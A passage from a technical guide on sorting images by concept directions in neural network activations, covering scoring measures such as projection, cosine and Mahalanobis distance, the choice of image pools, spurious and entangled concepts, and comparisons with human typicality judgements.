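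The example has two more images, D = (4, 0) and E = (2, 3). D matches the concept mean exactly along v but differs in the second activation, perhaps because of the lighting. E has typical lighting but falls on the "absent" side of the boundary. Even so, E is closer to the concept mean, at a distance of 2 compared with 3 for D.

The problem grows with the number of activations. Suppose a layer has 2,048 activations that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The 2,047 dimensions at right angles to v contribute about 2,047 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 64 across images. A shift of three standard deviations along v adds only 9. Real activations are correlated, which changes these figures, but unrelated variation can still easily outweigh the concept's effect on the distance.

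In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) averaged the activations of photographs of Indian roads. They then measured how far other photographs departed from this average using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the relative strengths of the activations. Turkish roads were further from the average than held-out Indian roads were, but standing cats were about as close to an average of sleeping cats as other sleeping cats were. So some differences in context or pose affect this score much more than others.

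The choice of measure may not matter much for concepts that are easy to tell apart. Ponde and colleagues compared images of cats, dogs and cars in two networks using Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distances. With each measure, images of the same class were closer together than images of different classes, and cats were closer to dogs than to cars.

In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for comparing activations by angle rather than distance. They made collages of four small pictures and took pairs that differed in some of the pictures. By adding and subtracting concept directions, they swapped the differing concepts between the two activation vectors. A perfect swap would leave the pair's similarity unchanged. After the swap, the cosine was closer to its original value than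 the Euclidean distance was to its own in all the models they tested. However, they compared images with each other, not with a concept direction.

An analyst can cancel the unrelated variation by also measuring the distance to μ₋, the mean without the concept:

‖a − μ₋‖² − ‖a − μ₊‖² = 2 a · (μ₊ − μ₋) + constant

When we subtract an image's squared distance to one mean from its squared distance to the other, the ‖a‖² terms cancel, leaving the projection onto the mean-difference direction, apart from a fixed scale and constant. Sorting images by this difference therefore gives the same order as sorting them by projection.

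### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance keeps the comparison with the concept mean but gives less weight to directions in which images normally vary a lot. Its square is

(a − μ₊)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ₊)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. If the first activation in the example has variance 1, the second has variance 9 and they are uncorrelated, the squared distance is 9 ÷ 9 = 1 for D and 4 ÷ 1 = 4 for E, so D now comes first. Image B still ranks low despite its unusually strong first activation, because this score measures how typical an image is.

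Subtracting the squared Mahalanobis distance to μ₊ from the one to μ₋, with the same Σ for both, again leaves a projection, this time onto Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). In the earlier two-dimensional example with shared noise, this is the tilted classifier direction that separated the images best.

The main difficulty is estimating the covariance matrix Σ. For 2,048 activations, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and an estimate from only 50 example images is not invertible. The analyst can use a much larger set of photographs or first reduce the number of dimensions. Müller and Hein estimated Σ from more than a million ImageNet images, measuring each image's variation around the mean of its class.

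They also found that differences in vector length distort the distance. Images with short vectors tended to score as typical whether or not they resembled the training data. Scaling all activation vectors to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance reduced the problem. In tests on 44 models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, scaling reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9% on average. It helped in all but three models. Ranking by a concept is a different task, but this result is a good reason to try scaling first if blank or very simple pictures appear near the top.

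Scaling to length 1 does not make the variation equal in all directions. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) represents a group of CLIP vectors as an elongated patch on a sphere. The logarithm of the probability density at a is then, apart from a constant,

κ γ₁ · a + β[(γ₂ · a)² − (γ₃ · a)²]

The vector γ₁ is the group's mean direction, while γ₂ and γ₃ point along the long and short axes of the patch. The number κ controls how concentrated the patch is, and β controls how elongated it is. Cosine similarity with γ₁ captures only the first term, so two images at the same angle from the mean get the same cosine, even if one lies along the long axis, where such images are common, and the other along the short axis, where they are rare.

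### Activations have no natural units

Multiplying one channel's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by ten leaves every classification unchanged, but it can change the order of images sorted by cosine similarity. Suppose the mean-difference direction is (1, 1) and two images have the activation vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2). Their cosines are 0.89 and 0.95, so the second image ranks higher. After multiplying the first activation by ten, the direction becomes (10, 1) and the cosines become 0.998 and 0.995, so the first image ranks higher.

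Steck and colleagues proved that cosine similarities are arbitrary in some recommendation models because training does not fix the scale of each dimension. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* attributes the problem to using cosine on vectors whose training did not constrain their angles. Training with vectors of length 1 removes the freedom to rescale. This defence applies to CLIP's output, but not to the middle layers of an ordinary classifier, where most concept directions come from.

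*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Mahalanobis distance is one, provided the analyst recomputes Σ when the coordinates change. For the other scores, a simpler precaution is to rescale the activations before fitting the direction, as one would for a classifier. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation over a large set of random photographs works, but it also amplifies channels that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise.

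### Sorting by directional derivative

Martin mentions another option, sorting by the size of the directional derivative ∇hₖ(a) · v, the dot product behind the TCAV score. This derivative measures how sensitive the network is to the concept in that image, not how much of the concept the image contains.

Suppose the "zebra" score rises by 1 for each unit along v until the projection reaches 5, and then stays flat. The derivative is 1 for images A and C and 0 for B, even though B is furthest along the concept direction. Sorting by this derivative can therefore put a striped image last, because more stripes would not raise its score.

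The method can't sort images at the last layer before a linear classifier, because the class score there is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so every image has the same derivative. Using the class probability instead would give different derivatives, but the resulting order would mostly reflect how certain the network is about each image. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p includes the factor p(1 − p), which is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. Most of Martin's zebra photographs had a probability above 0.9, so this factor could strongly affect their order.

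Analysts should also keep the derivative's sign, because sorting by absolute value mixes images in which the concept would raise the class score with those in which it would lower it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranks concepts instead of images, which is a more natural use of the derivative. It sums the derivatives over all images to get one importance score per concept.

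A related score measures how much a concept contributed to the model's output for an image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) does this for individual channels. The method starts with the score of a chosen class and works backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The images in which a channel contributes most can differ from those in which it is most active, because its contribution also depends on the later layers. The ranking of images also depends on the chosen class, since a channel may support one class and count against another.

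### Choosing a score

Projection is a good default for a first look at what a direction represents because it doesn't depend on centring and is easy to interpret. Centred cosine is a useful second score when the images vary widely in sharpness or contrast.

| Question | Score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which images are furthest along the direction? | Projection | Clear or familiar images may rank higher just because their vectors are long |
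| Which images differ from a neutral reference mainly along the direction? | Cosine, after centring | Images close to the reference may rank high by chance |
| Which images fall on the concept's side of the boundary? | Signed distance | The boundary depends on how the probe was trained |
| Which images are most like the average example? | Mahalanobis distance to the concept mean, or Euclidean distance if there are too few images to estimate Σ | Very strong examples rank low, and unrelated differences still count |
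| For which images would more of the concept raise the class score most? | Directional derivative, with its sign | Images without the concept may rank first |

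## Choosing which images to sort and reading the result

The image pool limits what a sorted list can reveal. Some image always ranks first, even when no image in the pool contains the concept. A feature that all the images share also can't explain why one ranks above another. The analyst should therefore decide what she wants to find out before collecting the images.

### Four kinds of pool

| Pool | Question it can answer | What a low rank usually means |
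|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection, with and without the concept | What does the direction respond to? | The image has features that the direction opposes |
| Images with the concept only | Which examples of the concept align best and worst? | The image is an atypical example |
| One other class | How does the concept vary within that class? | The image has little of whatever the direction captures |
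| Deployment data | What does the direction pick out where the network is in use? | The concept is absent, or looks different from the examples |

It is usually best to start with a mixed collection that includes images separating the concept from its usual surroundings, such as cars indoors and empty roads. For the "car" list described earlier, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues sorted 100 photographs that all contained cars. Broad road scenes came first, but because the collection had no pictures without cars, the result can't show whether an empty road would outrank a car in a showroom.

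Sorting only images of the concept shows how the concept varies, but someone has to label the images first. Another option is to sort images from a single other class, as Kim and colleagues did when they sorted necktie images by similarity to a "model women" concept. This keeps the main subject roughly constant, so differences in the rest of the picture are easier to see, but the result may not hold for other classes.

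Deployment data are the images the network processes in actual use. They often differ from the example images in camera, lighting or subject, so a direction that works on a mixed collection can fail on them. The concept may also be rare among them. If 50 of 10,000 images contain it, at least half of the top 100 must lack it, however good the direction is.

The top images in larger pools also have more extreme scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top image is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in a pool of 100, and 3.9 in a pool of 10,000. When comparing two directions, the analyst should sort the same pool by both.

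### Leaving out the images used for fitting

Sorting the same images used to learn a direction makes the direction look more accurate than it is. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained flattened probes that separated their training images perfectly but misclassified nearly one in five new images. Sorting only the training images would have revealed none of these errors.

Mean-difference directions have the same problem. Each of the n positive examples contributes 1/n of its own activation vector to the positive mean, which raises that image's projection by about

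‖z‖² ÷ (n ‖v‖)

Here z is the difference between the image's activation vector and the true average for the concept, and ‖v‖ is the length of the fitted direction before scaling. Suppose a layer has 2,048 independent activations with standard deviation 1, the true means for images with and without the concept are 3 apart, and the analyst uses 50 positives and 500 negatives. Sampling noise makes the fitted direction about 7.4 long. A new image with the concept scores on average 1.2 higher than one without it, while each positive example gains about 5.6 from its own contribution to the mean. Correlations between real activations reduce this gain, but the gain can still put the images used for fitting first.

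The analyst should also remove near-copies of the images used to fit the direction, such as neighbouring frames of a video. If she needs to rank every image in a dataset, she can split it into five parts and score each part with a direction fitted to the other four. The five directions differ slightly, so she should compare images by their rank within their own part rather than by raw score.

The network's own training images can also distort the list. Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, compared networks' scores with people's ratings of the same photographs. They used only photographs that were new to the networks, in case the networks scored training images as typical merely because they were familiar.

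### Reading the top and the bottom

The top of the list shows the prototypical images. The analyst should note what they have in common and then look for the same features at the bottom. If grass appears as often in the last 20 images as in the first 20, it probably doesn't explain the order.

In a mixed pool, the lowest-ranked images have strong features opposed to the direction. For a mean-difference direction, these features were more common among the negative examples than the positive ones. A "striped" direction fitted to close-ups of fabric might rank landscapes last because only the negative examples included landscapes. Stripes have no natural opposite, so this result would reflect a difference between the two example sets. The lowest-ranked images are easier to interpret when the analyst fits the direction to separate two named concepts, such as brown hair and black hair.

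When every image in the pool shows the concept, the lowest-ranked images are atypical examples of it. Martin sorted 500 grassland images by their cosine similarity to a "grassland" direction at a late layer of Inception v3, and displayed the top three and bottom three. He suggested that an analyst with a large set of concept images could do this to see what a direction represents. But six images are only 1.2% of the pool, so a viewer can't tell whether the bottom three are isolated oddities or part of a large group, such as a hundred photographs of dry, yellow grass.

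An image can rank last in a pool where every image contains the concept and still score higher than most images without it. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 3 for images with the concept and mean 0 for images without it, both with standard deviation 1. The lowest of 100 images with the concept then scores about 0.5 on average, which is higher than 69% of images without it.

### Why an image with the concept ranks low

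An image's label may be wrong. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, describe a picture labelled "banana" that seems to show a child in front of a banana tree. They checked a sample of 530 images from the picture's source, Ecoset, a collection of about 1.5 million images, and found no other clear errors. When errors are this rare, the bottom of a sorted list is a more promising place to look for them than a random sample.

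An image can also rank low because the object in it is small or partly hidden and activates only a few positions. To check this, the analyst can crop the image around the object and score it again. She should leave some of the surroundings in the crop, because removing them all would change the setting as well as the object's relative size.

An image with an unusual setting ranks lower if the direction has partly captured the usual setting. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle images show beaches and only 15% show turtles underwater. A random sample of 50 positive examples would include about 38 beach scenes, so the direction would probably capture sand as well as turtles. Images of underwater turtles could then rank last, even though leatherbacks spend most of their lives at sea.

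Sometimes a label covers more than one sense of a word. If most "crane" examples are birds, construction cranes will probably rank low even though their labels are correct. A milder version of this problem occurs with different types of the same object. Lake and colleagues found that OverFeat, one of the networks they tested, scored decorative couch pillows as more typical than bed pillows, while people did the opposite. They noticed that ImageNet's training images included few bed pillows. Images that rank low for this kind of reason often form groups of similar images, and the analyst can fit a separate direction to each group.

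Finally, the network may misclassify a clearly visible object. In the same study, a network classified a red bathtub as a dining table and a blue coffee mug as a bucket. Checking the network's predicted class for each low-ranking image is a quick way to find such cases.

The cause determines what to do next. A wrong label needs correcting, but removing underwater turtles from the dataset would only make it less varied.

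### Looking between the extremes

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that the images with the strongest activations tend to be easy to interpret but may not be representative. They compared single channels of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with concept directions that combined many channels. For each image, they used the activations to outline the concept and measured the overlap with a hand-drawn outline, dividing the shared area by the combined area.

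For many images of a concept, the best single channel had no overlap, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. The researchers then had a program pick an image at each decile of the non-zero overlap scores. For "dog" and "airplane", the combined directions gave informative outlines for most of these images, even at the lowest decile, while the single channels' outlines made sense only at the higher deciles. Viewers who saw only the strongest examples for single channels would have missed this weakness, because those examples looked good.

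Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite this advice with approval, though their sorted lists for "car" show only the top images. An analyst who follows it should include every image in the pool. Fong and Vedaldi excluded the worst failures by leaving out images with zero overlap when they calculated the deciles.

For a pool of 500 images, it is reasonable to display five images from each tenth of the list, chosen at random by a program. Five are enough to reveal common features but not rare ones. If 20% of the images in one tenth have wrong labels, a random five will include none of them about a third of the time.

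Equal steps work less well when the concept is rare. If 1% of a mixed pool has the concept, at least 90% of the images in the top tenth lack it, and the most interesting changes happen within that tenth. Looking at images around ranks 1, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 shows more clearly where the concept fades out.

### Using the scores to choose a cut-off

A sorted list doesn't show where the concept ends, so the analyst may need to choose a cut-off to count the images that have the concept or to select some for review. If a histogram of the scores has two clear peaks, the valley between them is a natural cut-off, once she has checked images on both sides. If the pool contains only images of the concept, a small separate peak at the low end suggests a distinct group, such as images showing another sense of the concept's name.

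If she has labelled images, she can place the cut-off halfway between the average projections of the two groups:

t = ½(μ₊ · v + μ₋ · v)

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this midpoint gave the highest accuracy for directions that had no boundary of their own. Their test sets had equal numbers of images with and without the concept, however, and a rare concept needs a higher cut-off. If both groups have normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, and their averages are Δ apart, the cut-off with the fewest errors is

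t + (σ² ÷ Δ) ln((1 − p) ÷ p)

where p is the share of the pool that has the concept.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have the concept. Their scores average 3, the other images' scores average 0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off at the midpoint, 1.5, selects about 93 of the concept images but also about 660 others, so only 12% of the selected images have the concept. The formula raises the cut-off to 3.03, which selects about 49 concept images and 12 others. The midpoint may still be the better choice if missing a concept image is worse than checking a false alarm. A histogram would not help here, because 100 images are too few to form a visible second peak.

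Some researchers set the cut-off with a fixed rule. Fong and Vedaldi counted a channel as active where its activation was in the top 0.5% of all its values. Choi and Lim flagged a background feature as a possible bias in a class if its average activation was at least one standard deviation above the mean for such features. If image scores were normally distributed, the second rule would select about 16% of the pool whether or not any image had the concept. Labelling about a hundred images on either side of a proposed cut-off is a better guide.

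### A sensible list for a concept with a TCAV score of zero

Martin at first sorted images only by concepts that had accurate probes and high TCAV scores. He then tried harder cases, including the "banded" direction described earlier. That direction ordered zebra photographs sensibly, even though its TCAV score for the class "zebra" was 0.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two activations, the first for regular bands and the second for zebra-like stripes, and the zebra score is

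2 × (second activation) − 0.1 × (first activation)

Three zebra photographs have the activation vectors (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), perhaps because the coat is progressively clearer. Sorting them by projection onto the "banded" direction, (1, 0), puts the third photograph first. Their zebra scores are 3.9, 7.8 and 11.7, so the photograph that ranks highest for "banded" also has the highest zebra score.

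But a step along the "banded" direction lowers the zebra score of every image, and the TCAV score is 0. The zebra scores rise only because the second activation rises along with the first. We can't tell from Martin's result whether his network worked this way. The example does show that a network may not rely on a concept even when the list looks clean and the class score rises with rank. To test whether it does, the analyst has to change the activations along the direction, hold everything else fixed and recompute the class score.

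### Whether prototypical images are typical

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. An image near the top of a sorted list is prototypical for the direction, but people may not consider it typical of the concept.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure typicality in a network. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) defines it as an item's position along a category's axis, so the most extreme item is the most typical. Sorting by projection ranks images the same way. The alternative is to measure how close an item is to the category's average, or prototype, in which case an extreme item can be atypical.

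Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, developed a version of the prototype approach. They compute

distance = Σ |ωⱼ| |aⱼ − μⱼ|

where aⱼ is the image's jth activation, μⱼ is its average over typical members of the category, and ωⱼ is the weight that the classifier gives that activation for the category. Activations that matter little for the category therefore have little effect on the distance. Their datasets had no typicality ratings, so they treated images as typical if the network classified them with near certainty. This means that their score can't serve as independent evidence of what people find typical, since a network can be confident about an odd image.

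Lake and colleagues made an early direct comparison between networks' scores and human judgements. They chose 16 photographs in each of eight categories, including bananas, teapots and pillows. Thirty people rated each photograph from 1 to 7 in answer to "How well does this picture fit your idea or image of the category?" The researchers then compared the average ratings with three networks' scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

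The average correlation was 0.67 for two of the networks and 0.63 for the third. Ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.92, so the networks agreed with people much less than the two halves agreed with each other. Within GoogLeNet, the correlation varied by category from 0.84 for coffee mugs to 0.07 for teapots. People seemed to compare bananas with an ideal, spotless yellow one, while OverFeat scored a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly.

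These figures came from the networks' class scores, but two of the networks did equally well with a method closer to sorting by a concept direction. The researchers averaged the activation vectors of 1,300 training images per category and compared each new photograph with that average using cosine similarity. The correlation was again 0.67 at the top layer and lower at earlier layers. The test was fairly easy, though, because the researchers had chosen photographs that varied widely but showed a single large object in plain view.

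A larger test gave weaker results. *The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023) used 1,500 category labels with five images each, and 902 people picked the most and least typical image in sets of five. The model score was the cosine between an image and the average of 100 to 200 images with the same label. The best layer of any network reached a correlation of 0.40 with people's choices, which is slightly inflated because the researchers selected it from many layers. Across all their tests of human perception, more accurate classifiers did no better.

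*From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) reanalysed these choices with five vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. It compared how well three scores predicted which images a person would pick as most and least typical: closeness to the category average, closeness to individual members of the category, and the output of a linear classifier, which is higher for extreme examples than for central ones. Random guessing would get both picks right 5% of the time.

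Of the combinations of score and network, closeness to the average in a network trained to classify ImageNet did best. It was right 15.3% of the time, compared with 32.75% for predictions from other people's choices. No combination was significantly better than all the others, so this is only weak evidence for measuring closeness to the average. The linear classifier named the category most accurately but was not the best at predicting typicality.

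Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, studied kinds of things instead of individual pictures. Their typicality data came from 250 people who had 30 seconds per category to name as many members as they could, and a kind of bird counted as more typical if more people named it. For each kind, they averaged the activation vectors of about 20 or more images and took the cosine between that average and the category average.

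Across 27 categories, the average correlation ranged from 0.015 for Inception v3 to 0.146 for the best vision-only network. CLIP reached 0.265 with images and 0.412 with words alone. These results don't contradict the higher figures from Lake and colleagues, because how readily people name a penguin differs from how well a photograph fits their idea of a bird.

Their pilot test is more relevant to sorted lists, which rank individual images. For birds in one network, averaging the images of each kind gave a correlation of 0.242 with human typicality. When the researchers instead used one random image per kind and repeated this 100 times, the correlation ranged from −0.247 to 0.469, so the choice of photograph could reverse the apparent relationship.

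*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) finds that different networks represent images near the category average more consistently than other images. So an image that ranks as prototypical in one network may also do so in a second, even if people would not call it typical. To make a claim about human typicality, an analyst should ask people to rate a sample of images from the whole list, without showing them the ranks.

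## Why the top images may not show the intended concept

An image can rank first for "car" because it shows a road, because its subject fills the frame, or because of where the subject stands. The probe's accuracy often doesn't reveal this problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that if a concept can't be linearly decoded from a layer, the probe classifies new images badly and the analyst notices. But a probe can classify well after learning something that only tends to accompany the concept.

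### Probes that never trained on the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it helps to predict the concept but isn't necessary for it. To find out how much such features can achieve, they trained probes without a single example of the concept. They used ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, and followed the same steps for each:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
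2. Run this probe on more images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the ordinary negatives.
4. Test both probes on 200 new images, half of which show the object.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second set averaged 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so the second set's gain over guessing was about three-quarters as large. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together.

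The researchers conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from spurious features. The numbers alone don't prove this, because step 2 selects images that score high along the first direction. Even if that direction captured "car" perfectly, random variation in the activations could push some images without cars over the boundary. A probe trained on those images would recover much the same direction and recognise real cars without relying on roads.

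The false positives are better evidence. Those for "car" showed roads and buildings, and those for "building" suggested that the probe responded to the sky. Those for "dog" showed other animals, which share fur and eyes with dogs, so that probe may have learned too broad a concept rather than a dog's usual surroundings.

An analyst can check her own sorted list the same way, by looking at the highest-ranked images that lack the concept. If the concept is cars and most of these images show empty streets, roads are probably raising the scores of the car pictures too.

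### Why a pool of cars cannot separate "car" from "road"

In the sorted car photographs described earlier, street scenes ranked first for the classifier direction, and shiny car parts ranked first for the direction trained on outlines. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues concluded that such prototypical images gave an overview of what a direction represents but were less effective than heat maps or synthetic images at exposing spurious features. Sorting was at a disadvantage in this comparison because every image in the pool contained a car.

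A simple model shows why that matters. Suppose a car adds the vector c to an image's activations and a road adds the vector r, whatever else the picture contains. If roads appear in a share p₊ of the positive examples and p₋ of the negative ones, the mean-difference direction is

v = c + (p₊ − p₋) r

Adding a road to an image then changes its score by

v · r = c · r + (p₊ − p₋)‖r‖²

The term c · r depends on how much the network's representations of cars and roads overlap, and the other term depends on the choice of example images.

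Suppose c and r are at right angles, and c has length 1 while r has length 1.5, since a road often covers more of the picture than a car. The table compares two sets of examples. Roads appear in 10% of the negatives in both sets, but in 80% of the positives in one and 30% in the other. The scores are relative to an empty room and use v without scaling it to length 1, since scaling wouldn't change the order of the images.

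| Image | Roads in 80% of positives | Roads in 30% of positives |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 2.58 | 1.45 |
| Car in a showroom | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Empty road | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| Empty room | 0 | 0 |

With either set of examples, a car on a road outranks a car in a showroom. An analyst who sorts only images of cars would therefore get the same order from both directions, and also from a direction for "road" alone. Images without cars are needed to tell the two directions apart, because an empty road outranks a car in a showroom with the first set of examples but not with the second. The pool should therefore include images with both a car and a road, only a car, only a road, and neither, and the analyst should compare the average score of each group.

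She can correct a mean-difference direction by making roads equally common in both groups of examples. A few extra pictures barely change a mean. If 10% of 500 negatives already show roads, adding 50 pictures of empty roads raises that share, p₋, only to 18%. Extra pictures help a classifier more, especially if an earlier version of it wrongly accepted them.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried another correction, which removes the part of the direction that it shares with the false-positive direction:

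v_new = v − (v · v_fp) v_fp

Both v and v_fp have length 1 here. After the subtraction, roads and plants became much less prominent in synthetic images for "car". But it also removes everything the two directions share, which for "dog" could include fur. The researchers suspect that subtracting several such directions could help, though they note that training with more difficult negative examples may work better.

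### Entangled concepts

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, define entanglement as a statement about ranking. The direction v₁ for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

a₂⁺ · v₁ > a₂⁻ · v₁

for every activation vector a₂⁺ of an image with the second concept and every a₂⁻ of an image without it. If "red" is entangled with "triangle" in this sense, sorting by the "red" direction puts every image with triangles above every image without them. Real lists seldom meet such a strict condition, so it is more practical to ask how often an image with the second concept outranks one without it.

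The researchers tested this on Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures that each contain four coloured shapes. They trained small networks on three versions of it. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be green or blue. In the third, all triangles were red and all red shapes were triangles.

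The "red" and "triangle" directions had no positive similarity in the first version and slight positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two "red" directions fitted with different random negatives. Red images scored about the same as random images on the "triangle" direction in the first version, but higher than random images in the other two.

A perfect "triangle" direction would have given the same result, because every red shape in those two versions is a triangle. A better test for the second version would check whether sorting by the "red" direction separates green and blue triangles from green and blue circles. The third version has no green or blue triangles, so the network didn't need to distinguish red shapes from triangles.

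Entanglement can also distort conclusions about what the network uses. In the second version, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of that class. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, since the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. However, the network may have used red as an extra clue without making mistakes, because red shapes were always triangles. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a general weakness of CAVs and probes, in which a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

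With photographs, the top images often miss the intended concept because of the example images used to define the direction. Nicolson and colleagues found that the "sidewalk" direction was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of their hedge pictures showed a hedge beside a path or road. The top images for "hedge" might therefore be suburban streets. The analyst could check this by adding garden hedges and streets without hedges to the images being sorted.

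Concepts that exclude each other have the opposite relationship. In Elements, the "red" direction pointed partly away from "green" and "blue", which Nicolson and colleagues attribute to how the network represents colours. But subtracting the negatives can produce this pattern even if the network represents each colour separately. Suppose there are k equally common colours, with mean activations of equal length at right angles to each other. Subtracting the average of all the colours from each gives directions with a cosine similarity of

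−1 ÷ (k − 1)

The formula gives −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues also found a weaker effect with six colours than with three. However, they fitted their directions with classifiers, so the formula is only a guide. Green shapes at the bottom of a "red" list therefore don't show that the network treats green as the opposite of red.

One remedy is to fit the directions together and penalise any overlap. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this for photographs of celebrities, where beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. They minimised

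L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L_CAV measures how well the directions fit their own concepts. Each row of C is one direction, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarities between all pairs. The penalty is zero when all the directions are at right angles. If α is too large, the result is likely to be a set of random perpendicular directions that represent nothing useful.

Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on the celebrity photographs and on synthetic birds, where they gave 70% of the birds with a particular beak the same type of tail. The directions became almost perpendicular and still ranked images with the concept above images without it almost as well as before.

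Perpendicular directions can still produce similar lists. Across a pool, the scores for two directions have the covariance

v₁ᵀ Σ v₂

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This can be large even when v₁ · v₂ = 0. If most men with neckties in the pool also have beards, bearded men will still rank high for "necktie". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that most directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so low similarity doesn't show that a direction captures its concept. A better check is to compare clean-shaven men in neckties with bearded men in T-shirts, before and after the correction.

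### How the negatives change the meaning

A mean-difference direction depends as much on the mean of the negatives as on the mean of the positives. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, warn that a CAV can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of images without the concept, a problem that earlier work largely overlooked.

Nicolson and colleagues ran into this problem with photographs of skin lesions. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a type of skin cancer, and fitted directions for clinical features such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures". With random images as negatives, the probes were only 50–65% accurate. They then chose negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the feature altogether, such as lesions with no visible vascular structures, and accuracy rose to 60–75%.

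The new negatives also changed what the directions meant. The direction for regular vascular structures now had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. With random negatives, opposites like these did not stand out as each other's closest matches. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused the change, which is easy to see with mean differences:

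v_regular = μ_regular − μ_absent

v_irregular = μ_irregular − μ_absent

Both directions include the difference between lesions with and without visible vascular structures, so images with regular structures could also appear near the top of a list sorted by "irregular".

The researchers decided they could not trust these directions to represent the intended concepts. However, a similarity of 0.11 is small, and some is reasonable because both concepts require visible vascular structures. This similarity is mainly a problem for an analyst who wants to rank lesions by how irregular the structures are. She should instead use μ_irregular − μ_regular, which removes μ_absent, and test it on a pool where every lesion has visible vascular structures.

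Brown and Kvinge showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that tampering with a concept's example images can change both TCAV scores and synthetic images. They did not test sorted lists, but tampering would probably change those too, because sorting uses the same kind of direction.

### Position in the frame

Nicolson and colleagues define dependence on position with a similar inequality. A direction v for "striped" depends on position if

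a_left · v > a_right · v

for every image with stripes on the left and every image with stripes on the right. Sorting then puts all the images with stripes on the left first, even though both groups are equally striped.

The researchers produced this effect in Elements by fitting directions to images with stripes on only one side. The "stripes left" direction then scored new images higher when the stripes were on the left, and the "stripes right" direction scored them higher when the stripes were on the right. The problem can also arise by accident. On ImageNet photographs, individual "striped" directions favoured different parts of the frame depending on which random images were used as negatives. These preferences disappeared only when the researchers averaged the maps of 30 directions, so an analyst who sorts by a single direction may not notice its preference.

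To see which positions matter, Nicolson and colleagues calculated the length of the direction's weights at each position:

S_hw = √(Σ v_chw²) (summed over channels only)

A roughly even map of S_hw suggests that the direction does not depend on position. High values show where the weights are large, but not whether features there raise or lower the score.

A concept direction can also rely on an unexpected part of the image as a proxy for another feature. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that directions for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates that the photograph was taken outdoors. Someone looking at the sorted images would see outdoor scenes with buildings and have no reason to suspect that the corners affected the ranking.

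A simple test is to mirror every image in the pool, score the mirrored copies and see which images change rank most. Mirroring won't reveal a preference for the top of the frame, so it also helps to shift the images up or down. Pooling the activations removes most dependence on position, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues still found some reliance on the corners, possibly because convolutional layers process the edges of an image differently.

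Another remedy is to flip the example images at random before fitting the direction. Nicolson and colleagues tried this for the concept "dark borders", the black areas at the edges of some lesion photographs. The original direction relied mostly on the top edge. Flipping improved the probe's accuracy, but the map of S_hw remained almost as lopsided. Repeating the mirror test afterwards is therefore worthwhile.

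### Large objects

Summing the score over positions favours large objects, as noted earlier, and can even put a weak match above a strong one.

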